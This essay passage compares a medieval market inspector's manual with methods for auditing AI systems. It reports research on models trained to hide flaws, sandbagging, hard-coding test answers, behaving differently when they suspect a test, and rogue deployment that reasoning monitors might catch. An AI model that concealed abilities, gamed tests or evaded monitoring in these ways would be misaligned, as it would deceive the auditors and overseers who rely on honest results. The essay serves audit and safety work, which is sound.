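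The method uses signals from inside the model to choose the promising answers, so an auditor with only black-box access could not use it in this form. It also starts from a given prompt, so an auditor who wants to learn how often customers encounter the failure still needs to know how often they send such prompts.

### Real conversations and fixed tests

The 3/p rule assumes that each sample is drawn independently from the population the auditor wants to know about. A fixed set of 30,000 test questions does not meet that condition if the auditor wants to know how the system answers customers. Rerunning the test may show how much the answers vary, but not how the system handles customer questions that the test leaves out.

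Fresh conversations also avoid the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, because customers supply new questions all the time.

Real conversations are not necessarily independent, though. Suppose one business customer in 1,000 has a faulty set-up, and a tenth of its conversations go wrong. If all customers are equally active, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. A sample of 30,000 conversations from across the service would probably include a failure. But if they all came from 100 customers, the chance that any of those customers had the faulty set-up would be less than 10%. Auditors should therefore spread their samples across customers and types of use. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and software developers use the same model very differently, so an overall average should be interpreted with care.

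Fixed tests are still useful for situations that rarely or never come up in ordinary use. An exercise in the textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) is to explain why no amount of data can show the value of an action that nobody tried in comparable circumstances. Similarly, if no customer has yet asked a system for help with a particular dangerous task, its logs can't show how it would respond, so an auditor has to make the request.

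Samples of real conversations can also show whether a system is changing. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording the initial distribution of a model's responses and comparing later samples with it. Total variation, one measure of the difference, is half the sum of the absolute changes in each category's share. If a system used to answer 90% of requests, refuse 8% and refer 2% to a person, and now answers 85%, refuses 8% and refers 7%, the total variation is 5 percentage points.

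The framework allows auditors to compare a system with either its original record or the previous period. Comparing only with the previous period would be a mistake. If the auditor tolerates a change of 2 points a month, a system that drifts by 1 point every month will pass every check and be 12 points away from the original record after a year.

Frequent checks bring false alarms too. If each weekly check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, an auditor has about a 65% chance of at least one in a year. After an alarm, it would be sensible to test a larger fresh sample before accusing anyone.

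### What privacy allows

Customers tell AI systems about their health, money and relationships, so a company can't freely share their conversations with an outsider. European data protection law also limits what the company may do with personal data. Some business customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, which removes those conversations from the sampling frame.

The auditor can still control the selection without reading everything. The company could provide a numbered list of conversations without their contents, and the auditor could pick numbers at random. This would work rather like the two keys to the Pyx, since the company would hold the records but could not choose which to show. Company staff or a program could remove personal details and review the selected conversations on the company's computers, and the auditor would receive the counts. The auditor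 would also have to check the reviewers, perhaps by planting conversations with known faults.

Filtering can distort a sample, however. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that large audits will need automated filters to pick out the relevant data, and that these filters add another source of error. A filter that removes every conversation about illness protects patients' privacy but also hides bad medical advice.

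*MATRI* (2026) describes how the team behind a multilingual assistant for maternal health reviewed its live conversations every week. The team removed duplicates, greetings and other messages with little content. Reviewers then looked for missed emergencies, needless referrals, calculation errors and failures to use earlier parts of the conversation. They changed the procedure as they found new kinds of failure.

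The team used these reviews to find problems and did not calculate an overall failure rate. That was the right decision, because the filtering changed the mix of conversations and the risk labels were not clinicians' judgments. An auditor who also wants a rate needs a separate random sample and a fixed way of judging the conversations in it.

### Inspection rates that change

It makes sense to inspect a seller with a bad record more often. Al-Shayzari applied a simple version of this when he placed the sausage makers near the booth, although he did so for the whole trade, regardless of each maker's record.

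The US military turned the idea into explicit rules in *Military Standard 105*, which grew out of work at Bell Labs in the 1930s and first appeared during the Second World War. An inspector tested a sample from each batch of goods, or lot, and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the result. If the inspector rejected two out of five consecutive lots, inspection became tighter. After five consecutive acceptances it returned to normal, and a supplier who met further conditions could move to reduced inspection. The military cancelled the standard in 1995, but civilian versions such as ISO 2859-1 survive.

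Fixed rules let purchasing staff run the inspections without a statistician, and suppliers knew how they would be judged. But the switching rules counted only whether lots were accepted or rejected, so a lot that barely passed helped the supplier as much as a perfect one. An AI auditor could also consider how many failures each sample contains and how serious they are.

Suppliers can also plan around a predictable rule that reduces inspections after a good record. Suppose a seller gains £1 a week by cheating and loses £20 if an inspector catches him. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught each week, cheating costs him £2 a week on average, more than he gains. If a good record reduces the chance to one in fifty, the average cost falls to 40p and cheating becomes profitable. He can behave well until inspections become less frequent, cheat until he is caught, and then start again. An AI company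 could similarly use more computing power or stricter filters until its weekly audits became monthly, and then cut back.

The simplest protection is a minimum inspection rate high enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. In this example, it would have to be above one in twenty. The auditor can publish that minimum and still choose the dates at random. A good record should also count for less after a major update, because the earlier samples came from a different system.

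AI auditors can check past output if the company keeps its logs, whereas food inspectors cannot weigh bread that has already been eaten. An auditor who finds a fault in June can draw a new sample from the earlier months, when inspections were lighter, and find out when the fault began. A company that knows this has less to gain from waiting for inspections to relax. Privacy rules and customers' contracts limit how long the company can keep conversations, and therefore how far back the auditor can look.

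## Tests for hidden adulteration, and what inspectors kept secret

Al-Shayzari gives the muhtasib, or market inspector, dozens of tests for whether a sample is genuine. Most need only water, fire, vinegar or his own tongue. Nobody knows how often inspectors followed these instructions.

### How the manual's tests work

Apothecaries adulterated Egyptian opium with horned poppy, the sap of wild lettuce, or gum. According to al-Shayzari, opium mixed with horned poppy smells of saffron when dissolved in water. Lettuce sap makes it coarse and faint-smelling, and gum makes it bitter, clear in colour and weak. Opium mixed with a different filler might show none of these signs.

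Al-Shayzari gives two alternative tests for camphor. Pure camphor floats on water and disappears completely on a burning rag, while a fake sinks or leaves ash. The water test works because camphor is very slightly lighter than water, while marble dust and gypsum are more than twice as heavy. But rotten wood, another filler he lists, can float too, and only the fire test would expose it. Sal ammoniac (ammonium chloride) would pass the fire test because it turns to vapour when heated and leaves no ash, but it sinks and dissolves in water. An inspector who ran only one test could therefore miss a fraud that the other would catch.

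Saffron was expensive, and sellers had many ways to fake it. Nearly every fraud needed its own test:

| What the seller added | What the inspector does | Sign of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Strips of boiled chicken or beef, dyed with saffron | Soaks it in vinegar | The strips shrink and change colour |
| Shredded plant stems, dyed and weighted with sugar | Tastes it | Sweetness |
| Ground glass | Drops it in water | It sinks |
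| Cornstarch | Heats it in water | The water thickens |
| A reddish-yellow perfume called khaluq | Adds vinegar and mustard | It turns red and stains |

Saffron that passes the vinegar test probably has no meat in it, but it could still be full of glass.

The test for musk, a perfume ingredient from a gland of the musk deer, was more general because it checked for a property of musk itself, so it could expose a filler that nobody had thought of. The inspector opened the bag and put some to his lips to check that it was "sharp like fire", as genuine musk is. However, the fakes usually contained some real musk, often one part to three or four of bark and resin and sometimes half, so he had to judge whether the sample was sharp enough. He could also spit the musk onto a white cloth to see whether it left a dye stain. Neither method would find the lead pellets that some sellers coloured with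 ink and mixed in, which showed up only when someone crushed the musk.

### Tests that modern chemistry doubts

Some of the tests are chemically sound. Sellers adulterated verdigris, a green copper compound, with green vitriol, which is iron sulphate. Al-Shayzari tells the inspector to sprinkle a sample on a hot metal plate, where the vitriol turns red and pure verdigris turns black. This works because heating turns the vitriol into red iron oxide and the verdigris into black copper oxide.

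The test for eggs is more doubtful. Al-Shayzari says that sound eggs sink in water and rotten ones float. Eggs lose water through the shell and take in air as they age, so the test shows roughly how old an egg is, but an old egg is not always rotten. He uses the same test to tell whether an animal was slaughtered or died naturally, since Islamic law forbids eating animals that died naturally. The slaughtered carcass is supposed to sink, but whether a carcass floats depends mostly on trapped air and the gases of decay, so the test is weak evidence of how the animal died.

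Other tests are probably worthless. A sprig of water moss is supposed to soak up the water from diluted vinegar, but moss cannot separate the two because they mix completely. Pure vinegar is also supposed to froth when poured on the ground, unlike diluted vinegar, but both pure and moderately diluted vinegar froth if the ground contains chalk or limestone.

Al-Shayzari says that honey mixed with water turns grainy in winter, but pure honey also crystallises in the cold, so this test could harm honest sellers.

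An inspector could have found these problems by trying each test on goods he knew to be pure and on goods he had adulterated himself.

### Planting faults in AI models

AI researchers have begun to check their tests in this way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden faults. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model, with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Each habit has four versions because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

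An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It is a small model by current standards. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden habit, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous, because an auditor who reported ten faults to a company and was right about one would not be much use. When the investigator could only chat with the model, it still succeeded just 35.5% of the time.

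One of the added tools, Petri, somewhat resembles al-Shayzari's list of frauds. In this study, it put a model through conversations based on 106 ready-made scenarios, and the investigator could read the 50 most worrying or bizarre results. With Petri, the investigator identified models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. The investigator's overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

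Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage and were not meant to cover every fault. The scenarios also distracted the investigator, much as an inspector looking for meat in saffron may overlook glass. After reading the summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

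### The touchstone and the fire assay

Inspectors of gold and silver had tests that measured the precious metal itself. The quick one used a touchstone, a piece of dark, fine-grained stone. The assayer rubbed the object on the stone and compared the colour of the streak with streaks from needles of known purity. Later assayers also put acid on the streaks, because it attacks impure gold faster. The test takes a minute or two and removes almost no metal. A skilled assayer can use it to judge the purity of gold to within a percentage point or two, though it is less reliable for silver. It tests only the metal near the surface, so it can miss base metal under thick plating.

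A fire assay is slower and much more accurate. To test a silver cup, the assayer scrapes off a little metal, weighs it, wraps it in lead and heats it in a porous dish, traditionally made of bone ash. The lead and copper combine with oxygen from the air and soak into the dish, leaving a bead of silver. If the scrapings weighed 10 grains and the bead weighs 9.25, the silver is 92.5% pure, the sterling standard. The test uses up the scrapings.

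Heat could also reveal what a surface test missed. According to al-Shayzari, some goldsmiths coloured silver so well that the colour came out only after a long time in the smelting pot.

An AI auditor can question a model quickly without changing it, much as an assayer tests gold with a touchstone. Training the model further may reveal more but changes it, so the auditor can copy the model first and train only the copy.

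The UK's AI Security Institute compared these approaches in a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. This is called sandbagging, and it could make a dangerous model seem harmless. A second team had to find which models were sandbagging.

The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Questioning the models was unreliable. Measuring their internal activity was more informative but also gave false alarms.

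The team then had another 80 person-hours and could now train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. But it also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If an auditor wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, the score after training is more useful, whatever caused the improvement. Accusing a company or its model of concealment requires better evidence. The contest was also small, with only one team of auditors, and Taylor and colleagues warn that ability hidden by deliberate training may be easier to bring out than ability a model hides without such training.

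### What deeper access has added

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers. Later evidence partly supports this claim.

In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The best tool, which worked from outside the model, raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text, which the model under test continued, and the investigator read the results.

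Some models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a tool that picks out topics in the model's internal activity, and in 15 with the text-continuation tool.

Auditors may still need more access than a customer has. Chat services usually format everything a customer types as a conversation, and the best tool works only if the auditor can bypass that formatting. With the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 points.

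The investigator also made poor use of some evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An internal tool pointed to competitive programming and its input and output formats, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on this evidence.

Information from the company may be more valuable than access to the model's internals. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work.

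METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access let METR state this limit without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

Part of the argument depended on the models' design, which prevented them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A monitor that reads this writing therefore has a good chance of noticing a plan. An auditor who only asked questions could not have been sure of that. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and they privately reported incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

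An auditor still has to decide how far to trust such statements. The companies could also remove their own non-public information from the report or leave the pilot without explanation. METR reports that they removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Most outside testers get much less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper recommends describing access by what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. A few days with a model's internals may not be enough to build a useful test, run it and fix its mistakes.

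Deeper access has risks for the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could infer details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, or leak ways around its safety filters. They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. Evaluators can also run some internal tests through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the model.

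### Inspection during production

Some adulteration was easier to catch before the goods were finished. Al-Shayzari tells the muhtasib to look inside sausages before they go into the frying pan, because the makers pierced them when they were nearly done. The fillers then came out and cooked over the fire, so the fraud was hard to detect.

He also wants the muhtasib to seal the pot of harisa, the wheat and meat pottage, overnight, because some makers took out part of the meat after the 'arif had seen it go in and saved it for the next day's pot. Goldsmiths were to melt a customer's metal in front of the customer and weigh it before and after. They were also to weigh any solder or jewels before adding them, since the weight of a finished ring doesn't show how much of it is gold.

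An AI system's training is like the cooking, in that someone who has only the finished model may be unable to tell whether the developer trained it on the test questions or rewarded it for hiding mistakes. Training records can answer such questions and help an auditor judge how much weight to give a clean test result. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for models trained with the combination of methods that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for those trained with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 habits. Finding nothing wrong is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour in the second group.

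An auditor usually arrives after training has finished and has to rely on the developer's records. The developer could change them later, just as a cook could remove the meat overnight. Records that show any later alteration would serve the same purpose as the seal, as long as they were accurate to begin with.

Kim and colleagues, whose assessors check how the work is done, recommend starting during development, when problems are usually easier and cheaper to fix.

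Companies keep changing models, instructions and tools after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that depended on a particular filter would lapse when the company replaced the filter. The auditor would need a reliable record of changes to know when that had happened.

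### Al-Shayzari's dilemma

A list of frauds can teach people how to commit them. In his chapter on cooks, al-Shayzari writes that he could describe many more ways of faking food, but fears teaching them to "the irreligious". He then names a book that contains them, *The Alchemy of Cooking* by the ninth-century philosopher al-Kindi, which describes meat dishes made without meat, omelettes without eggs and sweets without honey or sugar.

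Al-Shayzari does the same with drugs. He withholds the less familiar frauds but mentions that most of them are in *The Alchemy of Perfume*, and hopes that anyone who gets hold of that book will tear it up and burn it. A dishonest apothecary who read this would have learned which book to look for. Al-Shayzari is also inconsistent about withholding recipes. His chapter on goldsmiths gives ingredients and proportions for passing off silver as gold before he says that he dare not explain more.

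Publishing only the well-known frauds was still a reasonable rule. Dishonest sellers already knew them, so describing them mostly helped inspectors and buyers. A rare trick might spread if he described it. But leaving out the rare tricks also meant that inspectors who relied on his book would not learn to recognise them.

Al-Shayzari could have reduced that drawback by describing the signs of a fraud without its recipe. An inspector needs to know that genuine musk is sharp on the lips, but not how much bark to mix with it. He also advises the muhtasib to note the apothecaries' frauds in the margins of his register. A successor with the register could learn from these notes without the whole market reading them, though it is unclear whether muhtasibs passed their registers on.

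### Public and private tests for AI

AI auditors disagree more about how much of their methods to publish than about whether to publish them. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, so that different auditors apply them consistently. Publication also helps outsiders find mistakes. For example, because the problems in SWE-bench Verified were public, Epoch AI could estimate how many were faulty. A company that fails a secret test has a harder time showing that the test was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and tools so that others could try to improve on their results.

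But publication also led to the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Some test details are also dangerous to publish. If an auditor finds a reliable way to make a system explain how to carry out a cyberattack, publishing the exact prompt would help attackers until the company fixed the fault.

Auditors could publish their method while keeping the current questions private. They would state which faults a test covers, how they score the answers, and how often the test catches planted faults or wrongly flags sound models. They would publish the questions after replacing them, except for any that were still dangerous. Another independent auditor should be able to see the private questions, since otherwise nobody else could check them while they were in use.

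An auditor who uses both public and private questions can also check whether a model has learned the public ones. Suppose it answers 90% of 400 public questions correctly, but 70% of 400 new private ones. Chance alone would give the difference between the scores a standard deviation of less than three percentage points, so a 20-point gap needs another explanation. The model may have seen the public questions in training, or the private ones may simply be harder. To tell which, the auditor could write all 800 questions together and choose at random which half to publish.

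## How sellers passed inspection without complying

Several of the frauds in al-Shayzari's manual would have fooled the muhtasib, or market inspector, as well as the customer. Some traders tampered with their scales and weights. Others showed better goods than they sold, or kept two qualities and chose which one each buyer got. Al-Shayzari's warnings show that people knew these tricks, but they don't show how common the tricks were.

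### False weights and false meters

| What the trader did | How it cheated people |
|---|---|
| Stuck wax under the pan that held the silver | Less silver balanced the weights |
| Held a hand in front of his face and blew gently on the pan with the goods | The pan sank too soon |
| Lined a measure with gypsum, oil dregs or fig sap | The measure held less |
| Replaced a stone weight with a wooden copy | The copy was lighter, so buyers got less |
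| Buried the ends of needles in the wheat and barley grains that served as small weights | The grains were heavier, so people selling to him had to give more |
| Shaped customers' dough on a board with a gap in it | Some of the dough fell into a container below |

Some of the gains were small. The wax took one or two of the 60 habbas (barley grains) in a Syrian dirham, or about 1.7% to 3.3% of the silver. The muhtasib was supposed to test and stamp stone weights, but a trader with a good wooden copy could pass off a light weight as an approved one. The needles had the opposite effect, so an inspector who looked only for light weights would have missed them.

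Buckley's notes to al-Shayzari cite reports that muhtasibs in Fatimid Egypt beat and pilloried merchants over their weights and scales. So inspectors did catch people with bad equipment, but these reports don't prove that anyone hid needles in barley.

AI companies usually charge by the token, and the seller counts the tokens. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked the counts of 20 relays, which are resellers that pass a customer's request to a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and return the answer. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request.

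The researchers could see their account balances at six relays. All six had charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported, including the extra tokens at one of them. A customer who checked only the price per token would have found nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had changed the count or had added text to the requests, such as their own long instructions. They found the discrepancy by sending the same request to the official service, much as a muhtasib compared a doubtful weight with the official specimen.

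### The sellers of roast meat

Some slaughterers paraded fat cows through the market and then slaughtered others. Nothing was wrong with the cows people saw, so a closer look at them would not have revealed the switch.

The sellers of roast meat faced more tests and could get around most of them. A roaster who took the meat out early saved fuel and had more weight to sell, but the muhtasib weighed the carcass before and after roasting, and it had to lose a third of its weight to pass.

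Al-Shayzari tells the muhtasib to check during weighing that nobody has hidden iron or lead in the meat. He does not explain how the metal helped, but its effect would have depended on when the roaster put it in. Suppose a lamb weighs 30 ratls raw and 21 when it comes out of the oven. It has lost 30% of its weight, less than the required third, so it fails. With 1.5 ratls of lead inside at the first weighing, the recorded raw weight would be 31.5 ratls. If the roaster then removed the lead, the cooked weight of 21 ratls would be exactly two-thirds of that, and the lamb would pass. Lead at the second weighing would make the meat seem less cooked, so it would only be useful for cheating a customer who paid by weight.

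An inspector could also judge whether a carcass was cooked by its colour and smell, so some roasters smeared it with honey, which made it brown quickly and give off an aroma. Because honey changed only the outside, al-Shayzari's better tests were to pull sharply at the shoulder, which comes away easily from a cooked carcass, or to break the thigh and look for red veins.

Roasters who hid some of their lambs from the muhtasib evaded all his tests, because they could properly cook every lamb he saw. Al-Shayzari offers no remedy. The muhtasib would have needed a count of the animals from someone else, perhaps the slaughterers, to compare with his own register.

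Sellers could still adulterate a lamb's meat after the animal passed inspection. Those who sold minced roast meat bought cooked sheep's heads when they were cheap and gradually mixed in the flesh, or added kidney and liver while the customer was not looking. The muhtasib could not detect this by weighing the whole carcass, because sellers added the other meat later, at the chopping block.

### A special model for the leaderboard

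Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users who tried the public release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

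LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena tested the public version, several older models beat it. Meta had in effect submitted one model for testing and released another, like a seller who parades one cow and sells a different one. The tested model's lively style also worked rather like the honey, since it appealed to voters without necessarily making the answers more accurate.

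Meta had some defence, since the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and it had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental" (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). But readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena tightened its rules after the incident. Al-Shayzari describes a similar case, in which a cloth merchant sells a garment to his neighbour for 10 dirhams and buys it back for 15 so that he can tell customers he paid 15. He considers this unlawful even though the statement is true.

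A company can also gain by entering many models and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let a few companies do this privately. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

Part of the advantage is luck. As an experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

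Real variants also differ, so a company can learn what voters like. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but readers don't have to trust their view of their rivals to accept their experiment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that LMArena publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. This would solve the problem of the hidden lambs, since companies could no longer hide their failures. LMArena thanked the researchers for the feedback in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said it planned improvements.

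### When a reseller substitutes another model

Even if a leaderboard tests the right model, a reseller may serve a cheaper one under the same name. The customer sees only the answers, which vary between requests even when the model stays the same, so the substitution is hard to notice.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed an early test for this. They used four of Meta's Llama models, which they could run themselves because anyone could download the weights. They sent the same prompts to the original model and to a commercial service, ten times each on average. They then counted how many characters matched, position by position, in pairs of answers. If answers from the same source matched more often than answers from different sources, the service was probably not running the original model in the original way.

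"Model Equality Testing" reports tests of 31 Llama model services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, of which 11 differed from Meta's originals. The test wrongly flags an honest service at most about 1% of the time, so 31 honest services would produce well under one false flag on average. One company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

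A difference does not prove fraud. A company may have made a mistake in its settings, or it may have stored the model's weights less precisely to save money, a common practice called quantization. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Liang co-founded one of them, Together AI, and all its services passed, but the researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publishing.

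Later studies examined unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 whose services appear in 187 research papers, and tested three popular ones. Of 24 model services, 11 failed an identity check and three more differed substantially from the official models. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84% of questions on a medical exam through Google, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. A researcher who used one of these services could have published results about the wrong model.

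Fifteen of the 17 resellers gave no clear information about who ran them. Al-Shayzari had similar worries about isolated shops outside the main markets, and he told the muhtasib to check them every week because he thought most of their owners cheated.

The problem persisted by November 2026. Wu and colleagues asked 20 relays and the official models the same factual questions, and nine relays gave different answers on at least one model. Seven of those nine were among the ten relays that charged less than the official price. A gap that large between cheaper and more expensive relays would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result suggests that cheaper relays are worse but is not strong evidence. The researchers also did not choose the relays at random.

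### Paying for more thought

A reseller can also serve the right model but have it reason less than the customer paid for. Many models let customers choose how much reasoning the model does before answering, and more reasoning costs more. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a way to check for this substitution without access to the official service.

Auditors send the reseller many puzzles of the same kind. They send each puzzle twice, in random order, once at the reasoning level the customer has paid for and once at a lower level. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, either is equally likely to get the better answer. If the higher-level request keeps getting the better answer, the reseller must be treating it better.

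To decide when there is enough evidence, they imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets a fraction f of his money on the paid request each time. After s wins and l losses he has

(1 + f)ˢ × (1 − f)ˡ

pounds. The researchers average this over every f from 0 to 1 and certify the service once the average reaches 20. A reseller who treats both requests alike has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever getting there, however long the test goes on. Seven wins in a row give an average of 31.9, which is enough. After a single loss, it takes ten wins.

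Zhang, Zhang and Liu audited seven relays in this way. One passed all its audits, and the other six each failed at least one. Overall, the relays passed 69 of the 89 audits. Nine of the failures looked like downgrades. The other 11 looked like upgrades, in which a customer asked for little or no reasoning and got more. Customers who pay by the token are charged for the extra reasoning. At one relay with this fault, a single request cost about five times as much as at a relay that followed the instruction.

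The test assumes that the reseller is cheating until the evidence shows otherwise, so a failure is not proof of guilt. The difference between reasoning levels also changed over time, even through a channel the researchers trusted. For Gemini 3 Flash it ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points over four dates, so an honest reseller could have failed on a day when the difference was small. The method did not work for seven of the 27 models tested. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did as well on the puzzles at the low reasoning level as at the high one.

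### One product for the inspector and another for everyone else

Some perfumers divided a clay jar with a sheet of paper. They put ground saffron on one side and khaluq, a reddish-yellow perfume, on the other, and served each buyer "according to the gullibility of the customer". If the muhtasib asked for a sample, the seller could give him real saffron. A muhtasib who made regular rounds was probably easy to recognise.

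In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had automated this trick by programming its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Vadlamani and colleagues mention this case, along with a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on a software speed test, to warn that companies can engineer their results.

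An AI company or reseller could similarly recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending all other queries to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a threat but does not report a real case. A fixed public test is especially vulnerable because the provider knows the questions in advance.

Fairness audits have the same weakness. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The operator could use a fairer version of the tool whenever it suspects that a query comes from the auditor. If the auditor relies on past records instead, the operator could leave out some of the women it rejected, which would raise the apparent success rate for women. The auditor can guard against omissions by getting the total number of applicants from an independent source and choosing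 which records to examine.

### When the model suspects a test

In all these cases a person decided to deceive the inspector. Saffron does not react to being tested, and Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test. An AI model, however, may infer from the auditor's questions that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended this.

AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model is right.

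A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would with a real user, but the suspicion makes this harder to check. Suppose an auditor ran 1,000 cases and the model raised the possibility of a test in 960 of them. In the remaining 40, the auditor would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a particular fault only if it occurred more than about 7% of the time. Those 40 cases might also differ from the rest in other ways, and the model might have had suspicions in them that it did not express.

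It would help to know how often the model identifies conversations with real customers as possible tests. If the rate were the same as in audits, the model could not tell customers from auditors, so it would have no reliable way to limit its good behaviour to tests.

Training might also lead models to behave better in tests than in ordinary use. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, so a model could learn to do whatever earns a high score, even where its users would want something else. Such a model might behave worse when nothing suggests that anyone is grading it. An auditor could look for this by giving a model the same tasks with and without signs that someone will score the answers. A difference in behavior would show that the model reacts to those signs, but not why.

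This kind of reaction creates a new problem for spot checks, because the model may recognise the questions even if the company didn't know the auditor was coming. Investigators may also find no equivalent of Volkswagen's software, because the behaviour could have developed during training without anyone writing a rule for it.

### Buying as an ordinary customer

The simplest way to counter the divided saffron jar is to send a buyer whom the seller does not recognise. AI auditors can do this by paying for an ordinary account. *Real Money, Fake Models* did not contact the resellers during its study, because they might have changed their service.

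Test purchases can be very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a few options, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. The researchers ask five such questions repeatedly, 250 requests in all, and compare the reseller's pattern of choices with that of the genuine model. A test cost less than five US cents for each of the four models whose costs they worked out. In experiments with 16 models, the method usually detected when one model had completely replaced another.

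An anonymous account hides the auditor's name, but the questions can still reveal the audit, since few customers ask a model to pick a colour dozens of times. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could recognise such questions and answer them with the genuine model. Auditors can reduce this risk by using new questions that resemble ordinary work, though the answers take more effort to mark. Realistic questions would also make the model less likely to recognise a test.

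Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose the genuine model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute answers 60%. A reseller that always uses the substitute will score 30 percentage points below the genuine model. If it uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the gap shrinks to 3 points, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many questions to detect it. Gao's test did no better than chance when Cai and colleagues applied it to a mixture in which a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model.

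Tests for model substitution can also raise false alarms. Cai and colleagues found that commercial services never gave exactly the same answers as the researchers' own copies of the same models, even with randomness switched off. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's instructions or settings could make it fail their test. An auditor who finds a difference should therefore report it only as a difference, and ask the company to explain it before alleging substitution.

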